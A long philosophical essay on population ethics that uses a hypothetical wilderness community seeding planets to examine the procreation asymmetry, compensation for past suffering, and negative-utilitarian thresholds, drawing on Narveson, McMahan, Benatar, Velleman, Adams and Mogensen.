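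The problem is worst if there are no moral facts independent of what people value. Forethought describes two people who have both become classical utilitarians and so want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it, and which brains or machines produce it most efficiently. People would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give to a first intuition or to a theory's simplicity. It would be surprising if everyone answered all these questions the same way.

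A deep ecologist and an animal welfarist could agree on how many animals starved during the trial and still disagree about whether it had succeeded. More data would not settle the disagreement unless they had agreed beforehand on what would count as failure, and each would have an incentive to choose a test that favored their own side.

If there are moral facts, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but Forethought thinks the true view might seem so alien that they would not want to act on it. It suggests that if believing something is wrong always gives people some motivation to avoid it, they may prefer not to learn the truth. If it doesn't always do so, they may learn the truth and carry on as before, much as some people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

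People may also refuse to accept the conclusions that reflection leads to. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose advisers to help them carry out their views and seldom ask whether those views are wrong. A person who learned that a wiser version of himself would not spend money on his partner's birthday present would probably buy it anyway. Hearing the wiser self's reasons might not change his mind either, if he could understand them no better than a Sumerian priest could have understood why online privacy matters.

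These arguments are speculative, and they matter less where the doubt is factual. For example, if 15 of the 20 percentage points of doubt about the wilderness worlds concern what animals feel, waiting could keep much of its value even if moral disagreement is permanent. But someone has to collect the facts and care about them. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from people who protested against their own mistreatment, which chickens cannot do. The animals on a trial planet could not protest either.

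Exclusion can also affect how people later judge the excluded values. Forethought gives the example of Mormon polygamy, which Mill wanted outsiders to leave alone. The United States government put the Mormon Church under intense pressure to give up the practice, the church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. They may well be right, but their disapproval is weak evidence that the government was right, because its pressure helped to produce that disapproval. Similarly, if the civilisation excludes the wilderness community for a thousand years and its descendants then find wild planets repugnant, they will have to ask whether they have learned something or have only got used to the exclusion.

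## Is happiness forgone any more recoverable than suffering caused?

Suppose the civilisation excludes the wilderness community for a century and then concludes, on good evidence, that the wild worlds would have been a great good. It can start seeding planets the next day, but the animals that would have lived during that century never will. Their lost happiness looks just as unrecoverable as a century of suffering would be.

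This symmetry objection accepts premise 3, that nothing can undo past suffering. It adds that nothing can restore happiness forgone in the past either, so premise 3 gives no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that such losses are already happening, because stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. He adds that people need not be utilitarians to mind this, as long as they think that the value of good lives adds up and that a life does not matter less because of when it is lived.

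Some of the forgone happiness may only be delayed. If the materials for a wild world don't degrade, and the world will last a million years whenever it begins, then starting a century late doesn't reduce the total happiness. But if the world will end when its star does, a century's delay permanently loses a century of life, because the star burns whether or not anything lives near it.

### Stopping, repairing and compensating

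Calling a harm "irreversible" can mean that nobody can stop it, that nobody can repair it, or that nothing can compensate for it. If a factory poisons a river, the owner may be able to stop the poisoning by closing the factory, repair the damage by cleaning the water and restocking the fish, and compensate the villagers with money. If a villager was ill last summer, her pain has already stopped, and nobody can repair it by making it not have happened, but money or later good health might still compensate her.

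The earlier case for waiting depended on harm that the civilisation could not stop, which is a concern only for future suffering. Nobody can repair the past, so repair doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. The argument therefore requires that later happiness make up more easily for the happy century that never took place than for the miserable century that did.

Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, deny any such difference. For them, a later gain of 3 makes up for past suffering of 3 just as it does for forgone happiness of 3. The suffering's permanence doesn't make it any worse, just as it added nothing in the expected-value calculation. People with suffering-focused views disagree, and whether later happiness can make up for suffering, in the same life or in other lives, is a large question of its own. A defender of the argument can try to avoid that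 question by denying that forgone happiness needs making up for at all.

### Does anyone lose by never existing?

A starving animal is a victim, unlike an animal that never existed. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, relied on this kind of difference to answer the objection that utilitarians must have as many happy children as they can. He asked whose happiness the birth of a happy child would increase. Leaving aside the birth's effects on other people, everyone else is as happy as before, and the child is not happier than before because it did not exist then.

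Narveson compares this to a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their happiness is about to rise greatly. He plans to add a city of extremely happy Martians to the country. Average happiness in Fervia will go up, but none of his current subjects will be any happier.

Narveson nevertheless thought we have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable. People break the duty not to inflict suffering only if they make somebody suffer, as parents do when they knowingly have a miserable child. People who decide against having a happy child leave nobody less happy than he might have been, so they break no duty to make people happy. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes Narveson's later slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

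McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named this view the Asymmetry, and philosophers now often call it the *procreation asymmetry*. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than no life at all, but no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create a life that would be worth living. Many people's judgements fit this view. In another paper, Broome describes a couple who stay childless because they expect to be better off that way. Most of us think the good life their child would have had gave them no reason to have the child.

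McMahan doubted that Narveson could support both halves of the view. Narveson had also claimed that coming into existence can neither harm nor benefit anyone, which makes it hard to see how the miserable child has been wronged. McMahan suggested that Narveson was relying on a different idea, that an act is wrong only if there is a *complainant*, someone who exists or will exist and for whom the act is worse.

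The requirement for a complainant would supply the difference between suffering caused and happiness forgone that the argument from reversibility requires, provided that existing can be worse for an animal than never existing. If the civilisation seeds dreadful worlds, the starving animals can complain, whereas no animals exist to complain while it leaves good worlds unseeded for a century. The animals born after a late start can't complain about the delay either, because an earlier start would have led to different matings and therefore to different animals.

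But this last point is also a problem for the requirement. McMahan discusses a woman with a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to be disabled. If she doesn't wait, she will have a different child than if she had waited, so the child she has cannot complain that she should have waited. Similarly, the wilderness community could stock a planet with animals that live long, comfortable lives, or with different animals whose lives are barely worth living. If it chose the second group, no animal could complain, yet the community seems to have made a mistake.

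The philosopher David Benatar defends a stronger asymmetry. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, makes four claims:

1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. It is good for there to be no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody.

He argues that these claims explain why we are rightly sad about distant people who suffer but need not be sad about the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited planets. He also concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, because even a single pain counts against a life compared with never existing, while no pleasure counts in its favour.

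If Benatar is right, even the best wild worlds would be bad for their animals. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this conclusion is hard to combine with ordinary judgements about a single life. Benatar accepts that a life with some pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. A life worth 5 in one period and −1 in the next seems better than a painless life with mild pleasure worth 1 in each. If it is better, it is also no worse than never existing, despite its pain. Benatar could avoid this result only by denying that it is ever better to suffer a pain for the sake of a greater pleasure.

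Mogensen makes a similar point about populations. Suppose that a hawk and a vole on an otherwise barren planet would each have a life worth 1. According to the procreation asymmetry, the planet would be no worse with them than without them. Now suppose the hawk's life is worth 5 and the vole's is worth −1. If the hawk's gain outweighs the vole's loss, the second outcome is better than the first, so the barren planet isn't better than the second outcome either. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry therefore doesn't have to reject every world that contains miserable lives. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the hawk's gain can never outweigh the vole's loss.

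### Victims and beneficiaries

Benatar raises a more basic problem with explaining the asymmetry by counting victims. He is responding to the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who argues that only beings who exist at some time have interests. If so, failing to create a happy person harms nobody's interests, but creating one advances that person's interests. Refraining from creating a miserable person benefits nobody, because that person never exists. So if we counted beneficiaries instead of victims, we would have a reason to create the happy person and none to avoid creating the miserable one.

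Nobody wants to accept that reversed asymmetry, but because of it, a defender of the original has to explain why complaints matter so much more than gratitude. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, notes the objection that views of this kind just assume such a difference. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, doesn't share the intuition of neutrality. He thinks that creating someone who will live a wonderful life does something very significant for that person.

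Broome shares the intuition but thinks we have to give it up as a claim about goodness. Suppose adding a hawk with a life worth 5 leaves the world exactly as good as it was, and so does adding the same hawk with a life worth 6. Then the two worlds with the hawk are equally good, even though the hawk is better off in one and nobody is worse off. A defender of the intuition can say instead that a world with an extra good life is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without it. But then, as Mogensen explains, adding good lives can cancel other improvements as well as other harms. A change that makes existing people happier and also adds a good life might not make the world better.

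Total utilitarians count the absence of good lives as a loss, even if nobody notices it. Forethought gives the example of falling birth rates. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian may think the smaller population means an enormous loss of wellbeing, but nobody misses the people who were never born. Our lack of grief for empty planets is therefore weak evidence that their emptiness is no loss.

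McMahan (2024) defends a weaker asymmetry. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, he argues that we have a moral reason to create well-off individuals, but a weaker one than our reason not to create equally badly-off ones. This asymmetry suits the case for excluding first better than the strict version does.

The wilderness example shows why. Suppose the payoffs measure only how well the animals live, with their happiness counted at a fraction *w* of its usual weight and their suffering at full weight. If the civilisation can end the share, only the first period matters to the choice between including now and waiting. Inclusion is worth 0.8*w* − 0.6 in that period, and waiting is worth 0. When *w* is 1, inclusion is better by 0.2, as before. Waiting is better if *w* is below 0.75.

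But if *w* is 0, as the strictest version of the asymmetry implies, waiting is no better than excluding the community for good. Even if the civilisation later discovered that the worlds would be happy, it would have no reason to seed them for the animals' sake. Excluding the community would then not be a mistake as far as the animals are concerned, so there would be nothing to reverse. The argument therefore works only if forgone happiness matters, but less than suffering.

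### Who suffers when a value system has no share?

The wilderness community's members exist whatever the civilisation decides, so even someone who gives no weight to uncreated animals has to consider these people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, is neutral, with some restrictions, about creating happy people, but thinks it is important to do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. That includes people who have spent their lives planning a forest and are then forbidden to plant it. If they live for eighty years and the exclusion lasts two hundred, readmission comes too late for all of them.

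In this case, their disappointment probably matters less than the risk of mass starvation. But some value systems put nobody at risk. If a group wants to build stone temples on a lifeless planet that nobody else needs, excluding the group deprives its members of their project without preventing any suffering, so the special badness of suffering is no reason to exclude them first.

Other exclusions harm beings outside the excluded group, as factory farming shows. The chickens depend on the people who oppose it, but those people are a minority with too little power to end it. Forethought points out that there were no factory farms in 1900 and that humans now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. At that rate, they would slaughter more than 7 trillion in a century.

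Suppose the majority considers these opponents a threat to ordinary life and refuses them a share until somebody shows that farmed chickens suffer badly. If the evidence arrives after a century, the opponents can have their share, but it will not help the chickens that have already died. An earlier share would have given the opponents something to trade. Ord's Victoria could persuade Paul to give up meat only because she had money to offer. But a share would not have let the opponents close other people's farms, so the exclusion would not have caused all 7 trillion deaths.

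Arbital is optimistic that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it in a very rich future, because most people would probably gain little from hurting them. That protection depends on the group having a say. Moret is less optimistic about what the majority would do without such pressure, because humans already cause animals immense suffering for a small pleasure in taste.

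Mogensen reports that many people think chickens raised for meat have lives not worth living, but that Norwood and Lusk disagree, pointing out that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. If they are right, excluding the farms' opponents does those birds much less harm than it seems, and a total utilitarian might even regard closing the farms as a loss. Voles and chickens may both have dreadful lives, but for voles that possibility is a reason to exclude the wilderness community, while for chickens it is a reason to include the farms' opponents.

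The effect of an exclusion therefore depends on who uses the resources instead. The last column of the table considers only the greater weight of suffering and the losses of each group's members:

| Excluded value system | Who uses the resources instead | Loss if exclusion is the mistake | Loss if inclusion is the mistake | Safer choice while in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness community | Nobody | Good wild lives; the members' project | Wild animals suffer | Exclude |
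| Temple builders | Nobody | The members' project | Some wasted stone | Include |
| Opponents of factory farming | Meat producers | Farmed animals suffer | Cheap meat; perhaps some good animal lives | Include |
| Animal welfarists | Wilderness community | Wild animals suffer | Good wild lives | Include |
| Wilderness community | Meat producers | Farmed animals may suffer; good wild lives never begin | Wild animals suffer | Depends on which animals would suffer more |

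If suffering matters more than happiness forgone, we have a good reason not to create beings that may suffer until we are surer what their lives would be like. This is a reason to exclude a value system only if it would create such beings and whoever has the resources in the meantime would not. Excluding the wilderness community therefore helps only if the civilisation also keeps its planets from anyone who would fill them with something worse.

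## Can a later good life make up for suffering earlier in the same life?

Suppose the civilisation lets the wilderness community seed its planets, discovers that the animals are starving, and ends the community's share. Nobody can undo the suffering of a deer that nearly starved last winter, but the civilisation can feed the deer, treat its illnesses and keep wolves away for the rest of its life. If those good years make up for the suffering, a wrongful inclusion does less lasting damage than premise 3 suggests, at least to the animals that survive until it ends.

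### Outweighing and defeating

The good years might make up for the winter by outweighing it. If the winter was worth −3 to the deer and the later years are worth 5, together they are worth 2. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm called this *balancing off*. He contrasted it with *defeat*, in which a bad thing becomes part of a whole that is better for containing it. For example, a painting may be more beautiful because it includes a patch of ugly colour.

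Lemos (2010), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, sets out the formal version. A whole W defeats some of the badness of a part B if two conditions hold:

1. B is bad, and worse than W.
2. If W has a good part that is better than W, that good part is itself part of B.

The second condition rules out mere balancing. The deer's winter (−3) meets the first condition because it is worse than the two periods together (2). It fails the second because the later years (5), which are not part of the winter, are better than the two periods together. The good years therefore only outweigh the winter. The painting meets both conditions if no part of it is more beautiful than the whole.

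Defeat is possible only if the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Some philosophers think that this idea is incoherent or that the usual examples don't support it. Lemos defends it against both objections in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil*.

### Redeeming a bad decade

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) applies a similar idea to whole lives. Velleman imagines two lives that each contain ten years of unhappy marriage. In one, you divorce and immediately begin a happy marriage with someone else. In the other, the troubled marriage becomes happy. You are equally well off at every moment in both lives, but you regard the ten years as a dead loss in the first and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life may well be better. The later happiness outweighs the bad years in both lives, but it redeems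 them only in the second, by giving them a useful place in the story.

According to the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one when it changes what we can truthfully say about the earlier event and which feelings about it are appropriate. For example, once a struggling couple become happy, it is no longer true that they struggled for nothing.

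Velleman does not think the ten years become any less painful. He says a good adulthood might compensate for an unhappy youth, but we wouldn't say it made the youth any better. He thinks how well someone is doing at a moment is separate from how well her life goes as a whole, and that neither overrides the other. A person with a suffering-focused view could therefore accept everything he says about life stories and still care most about moments of pain.

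Critics who think a life is worth the sum of its moments reply that our preference for happy endings is a mistake. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* gives the hedonist's case using two women, Sally and Doris. Sally has more happiness in total, so the hedonist thinks her life is better. Doris is happier in the second half of her life, and we overrate her life if we give that half too much attention. Trout's *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence* adds psychological evidence that people looking back on an experience give too much weight to its most intense moment and its end, so they may remember a disappointing holiday fondly and book another.

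This evidence is a good reason to distrust a general preference for lives that improve. It is less damaging to the marriage example, because both lives have the same worst moments and the same happy ending. A critic needs another explanation for that example, perhaps that we can't help imagining regret about the divorce, even though Velleman has told us that the two lives are equally good at every moment.

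If Velleman is right, the difference between the two mistakes favours excluding first. He compares a politician whose years out of power end in high office with one whose years out of power end in a lottery win, and holds that only the first politician's struggle was worthwhile. Similarly, if a member of the wilderness community campaigns for thirty years and is finally allowed to plant her forest, her success could redeem the years of exclusion. Feeding the deer after a famine is more like the lottery win, so it would not redeem their hunger in this way. Success can redeem the exclusion only for members who live to see it end.

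### What would defeat the worst suffering?

In *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams asks how God could be good to people who have been through the worst things. She calls an evil *horrendous* if suffering it or doing it gives us reason to doubt that the person's life could be a great good to them overall. Her examples include torture, the Nazi death camps and slow death by starvation.

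Adams argues that benefits to the world as a whole cannot solve this problem. A truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child might be told that the accident was a side effect of God's creating the best available balance of moral good over moral evil. This would give him no more reason to think his own life worth living. Whether or not the wellbeing of others can outweigh his loss, she thinks that only something within his own life can defeat it.

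She also thinks it isn't enough to add happiness until the total is positive. Cobb and Timpe (2017), in *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat*, explain that the victim could then call her life good on balance while still seeing the horror as something that spoiled it. For the horror to be defeated, it must be connected in the right way to a great enough good in her life, and she must recognise at least some of that connection. Adams gives the example of Ralph and Sam, soldiers who become close friends in the trenches. They would not have enlisted if they had known how bad the war would be, and they would never go through it again. But the friendship matters so much to them that they don't wish the war out of their lives.

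Friendship may not be enough for the worst cases. *Problems of Evil* (Adams, 1988) argues that only religious views contain a good large enough, which for Adams is intimacy with God. If God suffers too, a victim's suffering can become part of that intimacy. Experimental Theology's *Christ and Horrors, Part 3* (2007) points out that many people die still overwhelmed by horror, so its defeat would have to come after death. A reader who accepts Adams's standard but doesn't believe in God or an afterlife has to conclude that many horrors are never defeated, and that the most a civilisation could do for survivors is outweigh what happened to them.

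### Does compensation excuse the harm?

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen objects that compensating someone does not justify having harmed him. A court may order you to pay someone you injured, but the payment doesn't make the injury permissible. Maitzen concludes that a perfect God could let a child suffer only if the suffering itself were necessary for the child's greater good, or at least the best way to achieve it. A blissful afterlife that the child could have had anyway would not justify the suffering. By the same reasoning, the wilderness community could not justify a famine by promising every survivor a comfortable old age.

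Seana Shiffrin makes a related argument in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with people on an island but can't ask them first. He drops cubes of gold from a plane, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad to have the gold, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has wronged him. She argues that a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save him from something worse, but not merely to make him richer.

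Creating an animal looks more like dropping the gold than like a rescue, because the animal was in no danger before it existed. If so, the wilderness community might wrong even a deer whose life is good overall. An obvious objection is that this would condemn ordinary parents too, since every child suffers something. Shiffrin regards having children as morally problematic, but not always wrong.

Adams gives a different reply to Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who insists that nothing could make it up to a tortured child. She separates the question of why God permitted the suffering from how God could still make the child's life a great good to the child. We might be able to answer the second question without answering the first.

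The same distinction applies to the civilisation. After wrongly including a value system, it can still ask what would make the surviving animals' lives good, and neither Maitzen nor Shiffrin shows that nothing would. Their objections apply earlier, when the civilisation is deciding whether to take the risk. It may count later compensation as a reason to expect less harm overall, but not as permission to cause the harm.

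The prospect of compensation also would not excuse the civilisation from preventing a famine it could easily stop. In *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?*, a reply to Maitzen, Lovering rejects the principle that we never have a duty to prevent an act that leaves the person affected better off overall. On his view, we might still have to stop somebody from breaking a man's arm even if we knew the man would end up rich.

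### Animals with no later life

A later good life can make up for an animal's suffering only if the animal survives it or can be brought back. A vole that dies of cold three days after birth has no later years to make up for its suffering. An animal that dies in pain after a long life has already had its good years. Those years may outweigh the painful death if we simply add up the good and bad moments, but Velleman doubts that a happy beginning can always offset a terrible end.

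Most victims of a long mistake would die before the civilisation could compensate them. Suppose the wilderness worlds last a thousand years, the number of animals stays the same, and each lives for about a year. When the civilisation ends the share, only about one in a thousand of the animals that ever lived there is still alive. In the earlier calculation, a mistaken inclusion caused a loss of 3 in the first period. If the suffering was spread evenly over time, the animals that the civilisation can still compensate account for a loss of only about 0.003.

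Even a survivor may be unable to benefit in a way that makes up for its earlier suffering. Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as an individual that lasts through time, and so cannot care about how its good and bad moments fit together. He thinks something can be good for a creature in itself only if the creature can care about it. He concludes that a cow can do well or badly at a given moment, but that its moments don't add up to anything, "not even to zero". A good summer would then be good for the cow each day without making up for the winter.

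I find this hard to accept, because it also implies that a year of pain is no worse for the cow than a minute of the same pain. Velleman allows, in a note, that the life of a person kept semiconscious from birth to death would be worth the sum of its moments. Treating the cow the same way seems more plausible. Its good moments could then outweigh its bad ones, but they could not redeem them, because the cow has no life story for the bad moments to be part of.

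Adams's account also excludes most animals. She says that horrors happen only to beings who can give their lives meaning or could develop that ability, and that this seems to require self-consciousness and a mind unified across time. A starving vole would therefore not suffer a horrendous evil, however much it hurt, and its suffering would not need the kind of defeat she describes. But this doesn't make up for the vole's pain. Cobb and Timpe suggest that God could heal people with severe cognitive disabilities after death, so that they could find meaning in the lives they had lived. Someone might hope for the same for the vole, but it would have to change so much to reflect on its life that we might doubt whether it was still the same animal.

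### Could someone rescue the dead?

In *Back to the Future*, Turchin proposes a way to give past sufferers a later life without relying on God. He thinks it could work for any animal, including dinosaurs. In his example, a woman is dying of cancer at midnight. One second later, a benevolent superintelligent AI creates a thousand copies of her. Each copy remembers being in pain at midnight, but is now healthy and learns that her cancer is gone.

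If the original woman is still in bed, there are now 1,001 people who remember being her at midnight. Turchin argues that the probability that her next experience will be that of a healthy copy is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If the original goes on suffering, the AI repeats the process from her next moment. Even with only one new copy each second, the probability that she is still in the original bed after ten seconds would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

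The AI would not need records of the people it wanted to save. It could generate minds at random until it had covered all the possible ones, sharing this enormous task with similar AIs in other universes. The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- *Identity depends on memory.* A later moment belongs to the same person as an earlier one if the later one includes a memory of the earlier. No soul or physical connection is necessary, so a copy made millions of years afterwards can be the woman's next moment.
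- *People should reason as if they were a random selection from their copies.* If someone puts 100 copies of you in closed boxes, 99 of them red on the outside and one green, you should be 99% confident that your box is red.
- *Each copy counts equally.* A simulated mind has experiences like those of a biological one and contributes just as much to the probabilities.
- *Everything possible exists somewhere, and the benevolent AIs have far more resources than the malevolent ones.* Otherwise, the rescuers might be unable to finish the task, or malevolent AIs could use the same method to draw people back into pain.

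Turchin thinks a sufferer unsure about the philosophy could still give the plan a 10 to 50 percent chance of working. That seems high for a plan with so many requirements. Four independent assumptions, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, would have only about a 6 percent chance of all being true.

A commenter on an earlier version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, objected that a person who suffered "still experienced suffering". This seems right even if all of Turchin's assumptions are true. The woman was in pain at midnight, and nothing that happens to her copies changes that. If her illness continues, someone will certainly be in the original bed ten seconds later, remembering every second of pain. The 1 in 1,024 describes what the woman should expect at midnight, but it doesn't reduce the number of painful moments.

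Turchin accepts that the plan can't reduce that number, but replies that it gives the sufferer an immediate way out of each moment. His first version would have added to the suffering, because the AI would have copied the painful moment itself a thousand times. After criticism, he changed the plan so that the copies begin with the relief. He also admits that the same resources could create much happier new people. He says an AI should not carry out the plan until it has proved benevolent and can judge whether the plan is good.

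So the proposal would at best compensate the woman for her pain, and only if memory is enough to make the healthy copies her. Even that is doubtful for the three-day-old vole, because it has so little to remember. Almost any comfortable young vole with a faint memory of cold would count as its continuation, so it is hard to see how giving the dead vole a better life would differ from creating a new vole.

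## Can the wellbeing of others make up for one being's suffering?

Even if nothing later can compensate a vole that dies young, other animals on its planet may do well, including the hawks that eat voles. To judge a wild world good overall, the civilisation would have to weigh the happiness of some animals against the suffering of others, and some philosophers deny that enough happiness can always make up for another animal's suffering.

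### Adding up lives

*Classical utilitarians* add up everyone's wellbeing. Suppose nine animals have lives worth 5 each and a tenth has a life worth −20. The total is 25, so a classical utilitarian thinks the world is better with all ten animals than with none of them, though she doesn't claim that anything compensates the tenth.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for judging societies in roughly this way. He asked which society you would choose if you knew only that you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. With an equal chance of living each of the ten lives, you could expect a life worth 2.5 on average, and you might accept the risk of the bad one. For a fixed number of lives, this test ranks societies exactly as the total does.

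John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat many people as if they were one. A woman may sensibly put up with a painful week for a pleasant year, because she will enjoy the year. Utilitarians extend her reasoning to a society in which one person has the painful week and somebody else has the pleasant year. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no larger social being who suffers the harm and then enjoys the benefit. In the example, no animal has a life worth the total of 25.

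Philosophers call this objection the *separateness of persons*. Rawls and Nozick were mainly concerned with how we may treat people, and the objection's implications for voles are less clear. Nozick discussed, but did not endorse, applying utilitarianism to animals and strict rights to humans.

The objection also gives suffering no special status. Nobody feels the total suffering of a thousand cold voles or enjoys the total happiness of a thousand hawks. Someone who thinks a thousand agonies are worse than one adds suffering across lives. If she also thinks no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for even one agony, she needs a separate reason for that view.

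### Suffering that nothing outweighs

Karl Popper thought that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, least of all when the pain is one person's and the pleasure is another's. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, reports that Popper meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Others turned it into a family of theories called *negative utilitarianism*, which Ord divides by how much weight they give to happiness:

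- *Absolute*: only suffering counts.
- *Lexical*: happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however slight.
- *Lexical threshold*: some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness outweighs it.
- *Weak*: happiness can always outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more.

Suffering-focused writers disagree about the value of happiness. Magnus Vinding writes in the essays from the Center for Reducing Suffering that he no longer thinks the absence of sentient beings is tragic, as he did when he was a classical utilitarian. Teo Ajantaival defends what he calls minimalist axiologies, on which one outcome is better than another only if it contains less of something bad. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* presents a less drastic view, that happiness and suffering may be "orthogonal". On that view, more happiness is a real improvement, but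 it never offsets intense suffering.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is often used to make a threshold plausible. The people of Omelas live in bliss, but only as long as one child stays locked in a filthy room, starving and covered in sores. Some citizens leave the city when they learn of this, and many readers admire them. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that these readers are weighing happiness against suffering, since leaving does nothing for the child. He thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using her, and they refuse to be part of it.

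Mogensen tests this by imagining that the child lives in a distant country and that Omelas doesn't depend on her suffering, but that rescuing her would somehow destroy the city. He no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considers a similar case from William James and reports that the change doesn't alter his own intuition. The wilderness worlds are closer to Le Guin's version than to Mogensen's, because the hawk lives well by eating the vole, and the community would have created them both.

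Mogensen also shows how to derive a threshold from two premises that don't mention one:

1. Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if each of these is only just not worth living.

He also assumes that we can compare any two populations (completeness), that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity), and that lives that are the same in both outcomes do not affect the comparison (separability).

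The first part of the proof extends the first premise from ten billion lives of agony to one. Suppose one life of agony were no worse than a thousand lives that are only just not worth living. By separability and transitivity, two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works if we replace a thousand with any other number, so a single life of agony must be worse than any number of the mildly bad lives.

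Now take a galaxy full of blissful lives. By the second premise, there is some number *n* of mildly bad lives such that adding them along with the galaxy would make the world worse. One life of agony is worse than all *n* of them, so adding the galaxy along with one life of agony would also make the world worse. The same argument applies to a galaxy of any size, so no amount of bliss could make up for one life of agony.

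Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, which seems to imply that it would be better if nobody were ever born again, since a long future will almost certainly include at least one such life. This is a claim about which outcomes are better, so it doesn't follow that anyone should bring this about. Giving up completeness helps very little, because the proof still shows that ten billion lives of agony, instead of one, outweigh any amount of bliss. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. With that many, we should expect ten billion such lives even if each person had only a one in a billion billion chance of living one.

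We could also reject one of the two premises. Rejecting the first may mean accepting that enough lives that are only just not worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that some lives are so good that no number of mildly bad lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory that allows this by measuring each life with two numbers, (*a*, *b*), where *a* covers what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and *b* covers minor pleasures and discomforts. We add each number separately across lives, compare the totals for *a*, and use *b* only to break a tie. A life at (1, 0) together with a trillion lives at (0, −1) comes to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which is still better than no lives at all.

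This could matter a lot for wild animals, because most of them die very young. Mogensen suggests that if their lives are not worth living, they may be only slightly bad, since they are short and the animals may be barely conscious when they die. The best human lives could then outweigh any number of them. But the wilderness community wants to leave its planets alone, and a hawk's life probably lacks the autonomy or meaning needed to outweigh them in the same way. If a deer's slow starvation gives it a negative value of *a*, the minor pleasures of other animals can never make up for it.

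### From agony to an itch in small steps

The most direct attack on thresholds is the *sequence argument*. Suppose we grade pains that last a day from 100, which is agony, down to 1, which is a mild itch, so that a sufferer can barely tell neighbouring grades apart. Suppose also that one being's pain at any grade is less bad than ten beings' pain at the grade below. Then:

- One being at grade 100 is less bad than 10 beings at grade 99.
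- Those 10 are less bad than 100 beings at grade 98.
- Those 100 are less bad than 1,000 beings at grade 97.
- After 99 such steps, we reach 10⁹⁹ beings at grade 1.

By transitivity, one being's day of agony is less bad than 10⁹⁹ mild itches. If a pleasant afternoon can outweigh an itch, then 10⁹⁹ pleasant afternoons can outweigh all the itches, and therefore the agony.

Ord gives a longer version that starts with a million people in agony, descends to a single pinprick, and then climbs from one happy year to enough happiness to outweigh the agony. He concludes that anyone who believes in a threshold must accept a sudden jump somewhere. The jump could come between two almost identical intensities of pain, or between some number of pinpricks and one more. Otherwise, some tiny value must exist that no amount of extra happiness can add up to. He finds all of these very unintuitive, though he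 can imagine someone accepting one of them.

A defender of thresholds might accept a jump between intensities. Perhaps at grade 70 the sufferer would give up anything to make the pain stop, while at grade 69 she can just bear it. One being suffering at grade 70 would then be worse than any number suffering at grade 69, and the argument would fail at that step. But it is hard to explain why a difference the sufferer can barely feel should matter infinitely more than the difference between grades 69 and 1.

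Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that the jump can be less extreme. They distinguish *strong superiority*, where any amount of one thing outweighs any amount of another, from *weak superiority*, where some large enough amount of one thing outweighs any amount of another. If the first item in a finite sequence is superior to the last, some item must be weakly superior to the next, but it need not be strongly superior.

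Their point also applies to pains. Suppose the first being at grade 69 makes the world worse by 1, the second by ½, the third by ¼ and so on. The total never reaches 2, however many beings suffer. At grade 70, the amounts shrink in the same way but start at 1.1. One being at grade 70 is then only slightly worse than one at grade 69, and two at grade 69 are worse than one at grade 70. But four beings at grade 70 make the world worse by about 2.06, which no number at grade 69 can match. The defender can therefore accept that enough suffering at grade 69 is worse than one being's suffering at grade 70, while denying that this holds when four beings suffer at grade 70.

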